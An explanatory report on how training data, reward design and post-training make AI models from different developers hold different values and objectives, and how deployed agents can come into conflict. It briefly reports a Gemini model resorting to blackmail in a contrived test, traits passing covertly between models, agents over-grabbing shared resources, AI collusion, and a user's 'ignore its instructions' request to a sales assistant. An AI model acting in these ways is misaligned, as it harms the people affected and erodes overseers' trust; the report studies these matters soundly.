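# Different objectives across AI systems: how training differences arise and when they bring deployed models into conflict

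## What it means for AI systems to have different objectives

A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a large body of writing. Several companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. People use them as chat assistants and increasingly as agents, which complete tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The companies train their models on different data, reward them for different things and hold them to different written rules, so two models can choose differently in the same situation. When a model talks to one person at a time, this difference matters mainly to that person, but it could bring agents from different developers into conflict when they bargain with each other or draw on the same budget.

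Whether two AI systems have different objectives depends partly on what "objective" means. People use the word for at least four things, which enter at different points in building an assistant.

### How developers make an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that language models learn from data, whereas most software follows instructions a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a network's connections whenever the output misses the target. A model's goal therefore can't be looked up in its code, and people have to infer it from the model's training or behaviour.

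A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, makes a poor assistant. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, Verma (2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. It may respond by asking for the capital of Germany and then of Italy, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another.

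Everything after this is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Imitation works quickly. In one of Verma's runs, 313 training steps raised the share of text fragments the model predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%. But a model can learn to imitate how a skill looks without learning the skill. Verma trained a model on thousands of records of people searching for information, including cases where someone searched again because the first results were thin. The model learned to write tidy queries, but when given a real question, it searched once and answered even though the results were mediocre.

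The next methods use judgements of answers. In preference optimisation, developers collect pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a reward model, another neural network trained on people's choices between answers, or from a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes both. Developers now typically combine supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting what a model trained on.

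*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, notes that the sub-stages of post-training differ between model families. In Verma's account of the published recipes, DeepSeek trained R1 with a small round of imitation, a large round of reinforcement learning, a second round of imitation on the model's own best outputs, and then more reinforcement learning. Qwen3's developers started with long worked examples of reasoning and put a merging stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

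Post-training choices have come to matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. But Verma's work suggests that early training still limits what later rewards can bring out. After reinforcement learning, the model's first attempts were right about two percentage points more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell by about three points. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model pick more reliably from what it could already do. Verma used fairly small models and a handful of processors, so this may not carry over to the largest systems.

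The last layer of objectives comes from instructions rather than training. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, writes instructions for it, and then a user types a request. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three principals are Anthropic, operators and users. Because operators and users give their own instructions each time, the same model can sell kettles for one operator and summarise contracts for another.

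### Four things that people call the objective

Suppose a kitchenware retailer builds a shopping assistant on a model from a large developer. A customer asks for a cheap, durable kettle, and the assistant recommends one for £60, although the catalogue also has a sturdy one for £25. What was the assistant's objective?

One candidate for a system's objective is the quantity that training increased. For a chat assistant, this probably includes the score from a reward model, which in effect predicts what people like to read. If the people who compared answers liked confident recommendations that listed many features, training may have favoured recommending expensive kettles, which have more features to list, even if none of those people had an opinion about kettles. The training score can also fail to track the result the developer cares about. In another of Verma's runs, the score stayed at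 0.50 while accuracy on the real task fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

People also use "objective" for what a developer has written about how its models should behave, in a document called a model specification or, by some developers, a constitution. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model must not pursue revenue or upselling on behalf of OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In one example, a person who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer is that the free plan may still be enough. The rule does not cover the shop's revenue. In another example, an imaginary shop called Acme tells the assistant to steer customers towards its own products, and OpenAI approves of a reply that does so even though the customer has asked for a competitor's. The ban on upselling therefore does not settle the case of the £60 kettle.

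A disposition is something else again: a stable tendency in the model's choices, which one measures from its behaviour. Perhaps this assistant picks the dearer of two adequate products in seven tests out of ten, for any shop, whether or not anybody has asked it to. Developers do try to make dispositions match the specification. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to generate synthetic training data and to rank responses. Still, a gap remains, and the companies acknowledge it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists four reasons for it:

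- Training may lag behind changes to the specification.
- Training can teach behaviour that contradicts the specification by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that real users produce.
- A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Askell and Carlsmith likewise call Anthropic's training methods "imperfect and imprecise". Companies gain little from such admissions, which is some reason to believe them, but the admissions don't show how wide the gap is. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios to measure it.

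Finally, an objective can be the task that a principal assigns. The retailer may simply have told the assistant to clear a stock of £60 kettles, while the customer assigned a different task that conflicts with it. OpenAI handles such conflicts by ranking instructions, with its own fixed rules at the top and the operator above the user. So when a customer orders a car-sales assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, the assistant should decline.

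The customer sees the same £60 kettle under all four explanations, but each explanation calls for a different fix. An engineer can begin to tell them apart by experiment. If the model still recommends the kettle after the engineer deletes the retailer's instruction, the instruction was not needed to produce that recommendation. If another developer's model, given the same instruction, reliably gives a different recommendation, something in how the two companies built their models caused the difference. Neither test shows whether the reward or the example answers were responsible, which is harder to find out from outside the company.

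### Three kinds of conflict

Deployed models can be at odds in very different ways. In the mildest case, they give opposing answers to the same question, as when one assistant rates a £25 kettle safe and another rates it dangerous. The models need not interact, and neither loses anything by disagreeing. The disagreement harms the person who has to choose between their answers, or someone whose case happened to go to one model when the other would have decided differently.

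In strategic conflict, one model gains what another loses. For example, a customer might send their own agent to haggle with the retailer's. Every pound off the price is a gain for the customer and a loss for the retailer, and each agent's best move depends on what the other will do. Bluffs and threats become useful, which they aren't when two models merely disagree about a kettle.

Agents that aren't rivals can still get in each other's way when they use the same resource, such as a machine, a budget or a road. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but a few thousand would leave other diners with nowhere to book, even though none of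 the assistants was trying to keep them out.

This last kind gradually becomes the strategic kind when agents notice each other and start grabbing resources. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test called GovSim, in which researchers had 15 language models manage a fishing lake, a common pasture and a pollution limit. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models are old now, so the figure is probably out of date. The mechanism is more durable, because when one agent begins to take too much, others often respond by taking more themselves.

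### Why the cause of a conflict needs its own test

The same report defines the terms used in much of this discussion, and its definitions differ somewhat from everyday usage. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how the agents' objectives relate and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but still cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. Agents share an objective in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do. Two agents that each seek a prize only one can win have matching objectives, but they do not share an objective.

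Conflict arises when agents have objectives that partly overlap, as most do, and end up with a wasteful outcome. An outcome is wasteful if another possible outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.

Collusion between AI systems is cooperation that people do not want. It is usually secret and at somebody else's expense, as when competing firms keep prices high together.

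Under this definition, one side can gain at the other's expense without there being a conflict. If the retailer's agent talks the customer's agent up to £60 and both sides still prefer that sale to no sale, there is no conflict, because the bargain has wasted nothing. There is a conflict if the talks collapse even though £40 would have suited both sides. Opposing verdicts fall outside all three definitions unless the two models are working on a joint task.

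For studying training, the larger limitation is that the definitions depend on what objectives the agents have, not on where those objectives came from. That is reasonable in a classification of failures, but it means you can infer little about a failure's cause from its label, as one of the report's own experiments shows. Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on the rules of the road. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. A separate model described each traffic scene to them, and they chose how to move. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training.

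Both drivers had the same goal, so this counts as miscoordination, but a difference in training caused nearly all of it. The result shows that training can make agents hinder each other even when they share a goal. It doesn't show how often deployed models clash this way, because the experimenters created the training difference deliberately and ran only 40 simulations.

Conversely, two copies of one model can end up in conflict despite their identical training. If one copy works for the retailer in the kettle sale and the other for the customer, they serve people with different interests. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Training the copies to serve their principals more faithfully might even sharpen the dispute.

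It is unclear how much of the conflict between deployed models comes from differences in their training and how much comes from the tasks that people assign. Existing lists of AI risks don't help much. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and found that only 7% of the frameworks covered multi-agent risks.

Conflict between agents can come from differences in their training or from the tasks they are given. In principle, swapping the models while keeping the tasks fixed shows how much of the conflict comes from the models. When three copies of one model share a machine and have jobs that cannot all succeed, differences in training cannot explain any conflict between them. In practice the two causes are likely to mix. Incompatible tasks give agents a reason to clash, while training may determine whether an agent asks its principal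 what to do or shuts down another agent's work. Who can fix the problem depends on this mix, because developers control the training, while the people who deploy the agents mostly control the tasks, budgets and permissions.

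## How the choice of training data sets a model's values

Developers choose training data for the base model, much of it from the web, and then choose far smaller datasets for post-training. Researchers disagree about which choice influences a model's values more. Values here means the positions a model tends to take on questions that facts alone don't settle, such as whether a country should admit fewer immigrants.

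The dispute matters for predicting how much models from different companies are likely to differ in their values. Most developers train on much the same web text, so if values come mainly from that text, their models should share most of them. If values come mainly from post-training, one company's choice of a small dataset could give its model different values from the rest.

### Slant in web text

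The older view is that a model inherits the slant of its training text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) supplied some of the best-known evidence for this view in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They gave 14 language models the political compass test, a 62-statement questionnaire that gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (liberal to conservative). Variants of BERT, an early language model, came out more socially conservative than the GPT models. The researchers suspected that the training data caused this difference, since early developers had relied heavily on books and later ones relied more on the web, where writing tends to be more liberal.

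A comparison like this can't settle the cause, because the models differed in many other ways. So the team also ran an experiment in which they further trained copies of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites and from the discussion site Reddit. Copies of the same model differed only in the text used for this further training. Left-leaning text generally moved a copy to the left, and right-leaning text moved it to the right. The biggest move was in the copy of RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit forums, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most moves were much smaller, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

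The copies also differed in how well they detected hate speech against different groups. Feng and colleagues trained each RoBERTa copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech. The copy previously trained on left-leaning Reddit forums scored 89.8 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The copy previously trained on right-leaning forums scored 88.0 and 86.9. Each gap between the copies is only 1.8 points, but on a large platform, the choice of training data could change which posts a filter lets through.

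RoBERTa and GPT-2 are much smaller than today's models, and neither had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. The experiment shows that training on this kind of text can shift a model's leanings, but it doesn't show that the shift would survive everything a developer does afterwards.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that web text shapes a model's values. The study sampled the training data of three models whose data are public, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to label each document's politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the balance of opinion in a model's data correlated strongly with the balance in its answers,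 at 0.88 on average. Olmo 3 is the only one of the three with public data from both pretraining and post-training, and its base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show cause. More importantly, the average correlation between the pretraining datasets was 0.96, even though the team had picked models whose datasets did not overlap. Falcon's answers would probably match Pythia's data almost as well as Falcon's own. Web text may well explain a lean that most models share, but it is unlikely to explain why they differ, because its overall slant hardly varies between datasets. The clearest exceptions were foreign and economic policy, where the datasets leaned the same way but to different degrees.

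Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples contained less political content than the web text in its main pretraining dataset, but that content leaned further left. Left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to one in the fine-tuning data, compared with 1.8 to one in the pretraining data.

### Example answers set a stance early

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' values changed during post-training, whereas most studies of values test only finished models. They started with base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts) from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They saved copies, called checkpoints, as training went on and asked each one the same 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration.

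Each checkpoint answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated how likely it was that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand and reported 92% agreement. Averaging over a topic's questions gives three probabilities that add up to 1, which Bhatia and colleagues treat as the model's value on that topic. They follow two quantities:

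- **Drift magnitude** is the probability of a stance at the end of a training phase minus its probability at the start. If the probability of a neutral answer on immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude for neutrality is 0.38.
- **Drift time** is the fraction of the phase's training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point, where "close" means within the 95% confidence interval. A drift time of 0.09 means that the change was nearly complete after 9% of the steps.

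The team trained each base model on one of two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers generated by a language model. Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. On the other topics too, WildChat made models more neutral and Alpaca made them more supportive.

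The contents of the two datasets are consistent with this gap. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Both datasets exist mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, and any opinions they teach are unintended.

Two companies could therefore start from the same base model, aim only to build a helpful assistant, and still release products that answer a question about immigration differently. Because the researchers changed the examples and held the base model fixed, their results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between data and answers. But the experiment began after pretraining, so it can't show how much pretraining had already shaped the models' answers.

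### When preference data moves a stance

Preference optimisation usually comes after supervised fine-tuning. When Bhatia and colleagues ran it on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the models mostly kept the stances they had learned from supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs changes how a model writes but gives it hardly any signal about which opinion to express.

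Ordinary preference data can still shift a model's values on some topics. On UltraFeedback, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 that Llama-3-3B had gained from imitating Alpaca. The same method raised it by 0.27 on climate change. Values changed less on abortion, where no probability moved by more than 0.13.

To see what happens when the two answers do differ in values, the researchers used a model to write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against. They then rewarded the supportive answer in some runs and the opposing answer in others. The outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm. These are the results on immigration for Llama-3-3B when training favoured support:

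| Method | What restrains the change | Rise in probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model | 0.00 |
| SimPO | A target margin, after which the training signal fades | 0.15 |
| DPO | A comparison with the fine-tuned model's probabilities | 0.53 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) relies on a reward model, which can have value biases of its own. PPO maximises roughly *r* − β*D*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *D* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. When the team lowered β, stances moved more.

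Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. For each answer, it computes the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the fine-tuned model, and training makes this ratio larger for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. In these runs, DPO strongly amplified stances the model already tended to take. When training favoured opposition to immigration, which the fine-tuned model seldom expressed, DPO shifted the model only partly towards that stance.

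SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the fine-tuned model from the calculation. It only requires the chosen answer to be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin, after adjusting for length.

Training on the same pairs of answers can thus leave one model's values unchanged and shift another's by half the scale. A developer who wants to change a model's values this way needs pairs in which the two answers express different values, and a training method that allows the model's values to change.

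### From base model to chat model

These were laboratory runs on public datasets. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the effects of companies' own post-training. They compared seven pairs of released models, each a base model and the chat model its developer made from it. Three developers were Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

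Each question described a dispute between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the aircraft's owner blames a navigation error. The model had to answer A or B to indicate which country acted more justifiably. The researchers took the probability the model gave each letter and calculated the logarithm of their ratio, a measure called log-odds. Zero means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

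A model might pick option A out of habit, so the study presented the countries in both orders and averaged the results. It also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model with a real preference should then give the opposite answer, and the main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios where this happened reliably.

On favouring China in English, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 as a base model, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91 as a chat model. That is about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China. The four Chinese families were far from uniform:

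| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

In six of the seven families, all except Yi, the change went in the direction one would guess from the developer's region. If each direction were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would come up one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the pattern is only suggestive. A test that also counted the size of the changes gave p = 0.032, but it used the same seven families. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. GLM's starting point is doubtful because its "base" model behaved unlike the other six and may already have learned from instruction-style data.

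When Bladon and Bent used invented countries, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which has a Chinese-sounding name, and least favoured the English-sounding Bretherland, so its preference did not depend on facts about real countries. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible weakened its preference for China by roughly a third to a half. Language also affected the preferences of at least one model. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, scored −1.46 on favouring France in English and +0.45 in French.

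The study can't show whether Alibaba set out to make Qwen favour China or whether this was a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness or caution. It also can't show which step of post-training was responsible.

Base models are also hard to test because they are poor at multiple-choice questions. A base model might have a bias that the test doesn't detect, in which case post-training would reveal the bias instead of creating it. Mistral's base model assigned only 0.04% of its probability to the letters A and B combined, so its score means little. Qwen's base model assigned them over 99%, which makes its neutral score harder to dismiss.

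But even Qwen's result depends on the answer format. When the chat models gave a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen's log-odds fell to +0.84, and its choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Someone chatting with Qwen might therefore see much less of this preference than the headline figure suggests. The result may also not carry over to larger models, since the models in all seven pairs had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the other hand, the scenarios left out Taiwan, Hong Kong and other subjects on which Bladon and Bent expect Chinese models' preferences to be strongest.

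### How finished models describe political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. The request didn't mention opinions, and it was more ordinary than asking a chatbot to pick A or B in a border dispute, which people rarely do. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive its description was on a five-point scale. They tested each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it officially supported.

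How positive the models were about political figures varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt. American models prompted in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The Chinese models were mostly more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

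The effect of language suggests that pretraining is one cause, because a model learns a language largely from what people have written in it. The differences between American models working in English suggest that developers' choices are another, but those choices could include which texts to collect as well as how to post-train. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes because most of the companies disclose too little.

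Their findings also seem to conflict with the forced-choice results. In Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen 2.5 was by far the most pro-China of the Chinese models. Buyl and colleagues tested a larger Qwen 2.5 in Chinese and placed it towards the American and European end of the Chinese group, with Baidu's model at the other end. The studies differed in language, model size and type of question, and researchers dispute how much tests of political bias measure at all. At the least, a result from one version of a model in one language does not reliably show how the whole family behaves.

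The descriptions date from late 2024. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3. Each model was asked to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy" or "the aggressor", without being told which language that was. When the request was in Ukrainian, all eight chose Russian. Across all the languages, the four Chinese models' choices were the most alike, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models. Region seems to be a rough guide to behaviour, but this study can't show that training data causes the pattern either.

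### Traits that pass through another model's answers

Developers often have one model, the teacher, write example answers to train another, the student. WildChat's neutrality probably passed from GPT-3.5 to Llama this way. Anyone who read the WildChat conversations could have noticed it, but some traits pass from teacher to student without being visible in the examples.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that made subliminal learning known. The researchers instructed a teacher model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which never mentioned the trait. The student sometimes acquired the trait anyway, so it might name the cat as its favourite animal and make cat puns. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and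 GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model.

Subliminal learning in this sense requires a teacher and a student from the same base model, probably because two copies of one base model begin with identical connection strengths. The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training adjusts the student's connections until it produces similar numbers, and because those connections started out the same as the teacher's, the adjustment also makes the student more likely to talk about cats. In a separately built model, the connections that affect the numbers have no particular link with cats, so the student learns only to produce the numbers.

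It is unclear how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the model's original connections unchanged and training a small add-on. If that is right, the effect may not appear when a developer fine-tunes the whole model.

Traits can also pass between models that don't share a base. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teacher models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, the student doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test, both odd habits of Gemini models. With answers from other developers' models, the habits did not persist. The two Gemini models started from different connection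 strengths, so subliminal learning can't explain the transfer. The researchers don't know exactly what in the answers carried the habits across.

About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, and removing all of these prompts barely reduced the model's confusion about the year. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's did remove it. A model trained on a competitor's output may therefore acquire some of the competing model's dispositions even after the developer screens the data, which would make the two companies' models more alike.

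### Which stage the evidence favours

The evidence favours post-training, especially supervised fine-tuning, as the source of differences between models' values. Swapping one set of example answers for another changed a model's stance within the first tenth of training, whereas the public pretraining datasets are too similar to explain much of the difference.

Pretraining is a more likely source of what models have in common than later training, but it also leaves some differences that later training doesn't erase. When Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on the same examples as Olmo 3, Gemini still expressed more negative emotion than Olmo after being repeatedly told it was wrong.

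*It's the Humans, Not the Data* is therefore a misleading title for this evidence. Example answers are data too, and people also decide what goes into a pretraining set. Bladon and Bent found their base models nearly neutral, while Ceron and colleagues found leanings in theirs. These results are compatible because the first team asked about disputes between countries and the second about domestic and foreign policy. Both teams also warn that base models answer such questions unreliably.

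The evidence on causes comes mostly from small models with public weights. An exception is Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with their base models after supervised fine-tuning alone. The released versions had further training, such as reinforcement learning, but the two sets behaved much alike on tests of refusals, cheating on programming tasks and responses to ethical dilemmas.

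This suggests that supervised fine-tuning can matter as much in large models as in small ones. But every model in the experiment had both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the results can't separate their effects, and the experiment tested safety behaviour rather than political opinions. Google DeepMind's researchers also caution that the result may not hold for other developers' models.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on most frontier models, or trace a difference between two of them to a dataset, because the companies keep the base models and fine-tuning data secret. The line between pretraining and fine-tuning may also be less clear inside the companies than in these studies. If a developer mixes instruction-style examples into pretraining, as Zhipu may have done with GLM, even comparing the base model with the chat model will understate the effect of those examples.

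## How reward design separates models, and how rewards miss their target

Most developers also train their models with a reward. Two developers could take the same model, reward it for different things and end up with assistants that give opposite advice.

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The assistant might say bluntly that they could easily lose all of it, or soothe them by praising their loyalty and wishing them luck. Its choice depends partly on which answer the reward favours and partly on how strongly training optimises the model for that reward.

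### From people's judgements to a reward

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to scores. In the version that Bhatia and colleagues use, each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(blunt preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(blunt) − *r*(soothing)

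If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. If 73 out of 100 people preferred the blunt answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Adding ten points to both answers would not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same request.

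The formula leaves out why someone preferred an answer. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that a person might prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or shorter, and that a single score blends these reasons. If the truthful answers in the comparisons also tended to be polite, a reward model could learn to score politeness even though people mostly cared about truth.

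### From the reward to a trained model

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with the kind of penalty that PPO uses. It discourages moves away from the reference model, which is the version of the assistant that this stage of training starts from. Training looks for the answer probabilities *p* that maximise

average of *r*(*y*) − β × *D*, where *D* = average of log(*p*(*y*) / *p*ref(*y*))

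Here *y* is an answer, *p*ref is its probability under the reference model, and both averages are over the answers the trained model gives. *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the trained model gives every answer as often as the reference model does, and grows as the two models' answer probabilities become more different. As before, β sets the weight of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

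*p*(*y*) is proportional to *p*ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

The exponential can be derived from the benefit of giving an answer slightly more probability. Apart from a constant, this benefit is *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*) / *p*ref(*y*)). If it were higher for one answer than for another, training could still improve the result by moving probability towards the first. At the best solution, the benefit must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for *p* gives the exponential. Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a higher value means a weaker penalty.

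Suppose the reference model gives the blunt and the soothing answer equally often. Developer A's reward is 1 for the blunt answer and 0 for the soothing one, and developer B's is the reverse. At β = 1, A's training multiplies the weight of the blunt answer by exp(1), or about 2.72, and leaves the weight of the soothing one unchanged. The blunt answer's share becomes 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 54.6, and the share becomes 98%.

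| Share of blunt answers after training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, who rewards the blunt answer | 73% | 98% |
| Developer B, who rewards the soothing answer | 27% | 2% |

The Bradley-Terry formula also gave 73% for a gap of 1, so at β = 1, A's model gives the blunt answer about as often as people preferred it. At β = 0.25, it gives that answer nearly always, even though 27% of people preferred the other one. Two companies whose raters disagree only moderately could therefore release assistants that almost never give the same answer about the restaurant.

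The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave the blunt answer 10% of the time, A's training would raise the share to 23% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 0.25. If the reference model never gave the blunt answer, no reward could produce one, because training multiplies the reference model's probability, and zero times anything is zero. This fits Verma's finding that reinforcement learning mostly made a model choose more reliably among things it could already do.

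Real training only approximates this solution. A developer can stop a run early, and a model has far more than two possible answers. The formula is still useful because it shows separately how the reference model and the reward make models differ.

### Reward models have values of their own

The reward depends on more than the people who compared the answers. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it keeps some of the values it had before it was trained to score answers.

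Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. Their earlier work had identified two reward models that one developer built with the same preference data, one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom".

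To check whether this result was specific to one question, the team used 54 versions of it and a list of words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing ever, which suggests that the scores reflect something like a preference rather than a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

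The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards, but it appeared at the top of the rankings, which matters most for training. The ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models, including the base versions with no post-training. One of their tests runs the exponential solution backwards. If a reward turns a reference model into a trained one, then the two models' probabilities reveal what the reward must have been:

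*r*(*y*) = β log(*p*(*y*) / *p*ref(*y*)) + a constant

The reward that would turn one model into another can be calculated for any two models, even if neither came from the other. The researchers calculated it for turning Gemma into Llama, giving less weight to tokens that neither model was likely to produce. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

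Training on more human judgements can narrow this gap but does not always remove it. The team trained its own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others. Another group's pair of reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

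These results complicate the claim that differences between models come mainly from post-training. Pretraining can affect the trained model through both the reference model and the reward. Two companies could buy the same set of human comparisons and still train towards somewhat different targets because they built their reward models on different pretrained models.

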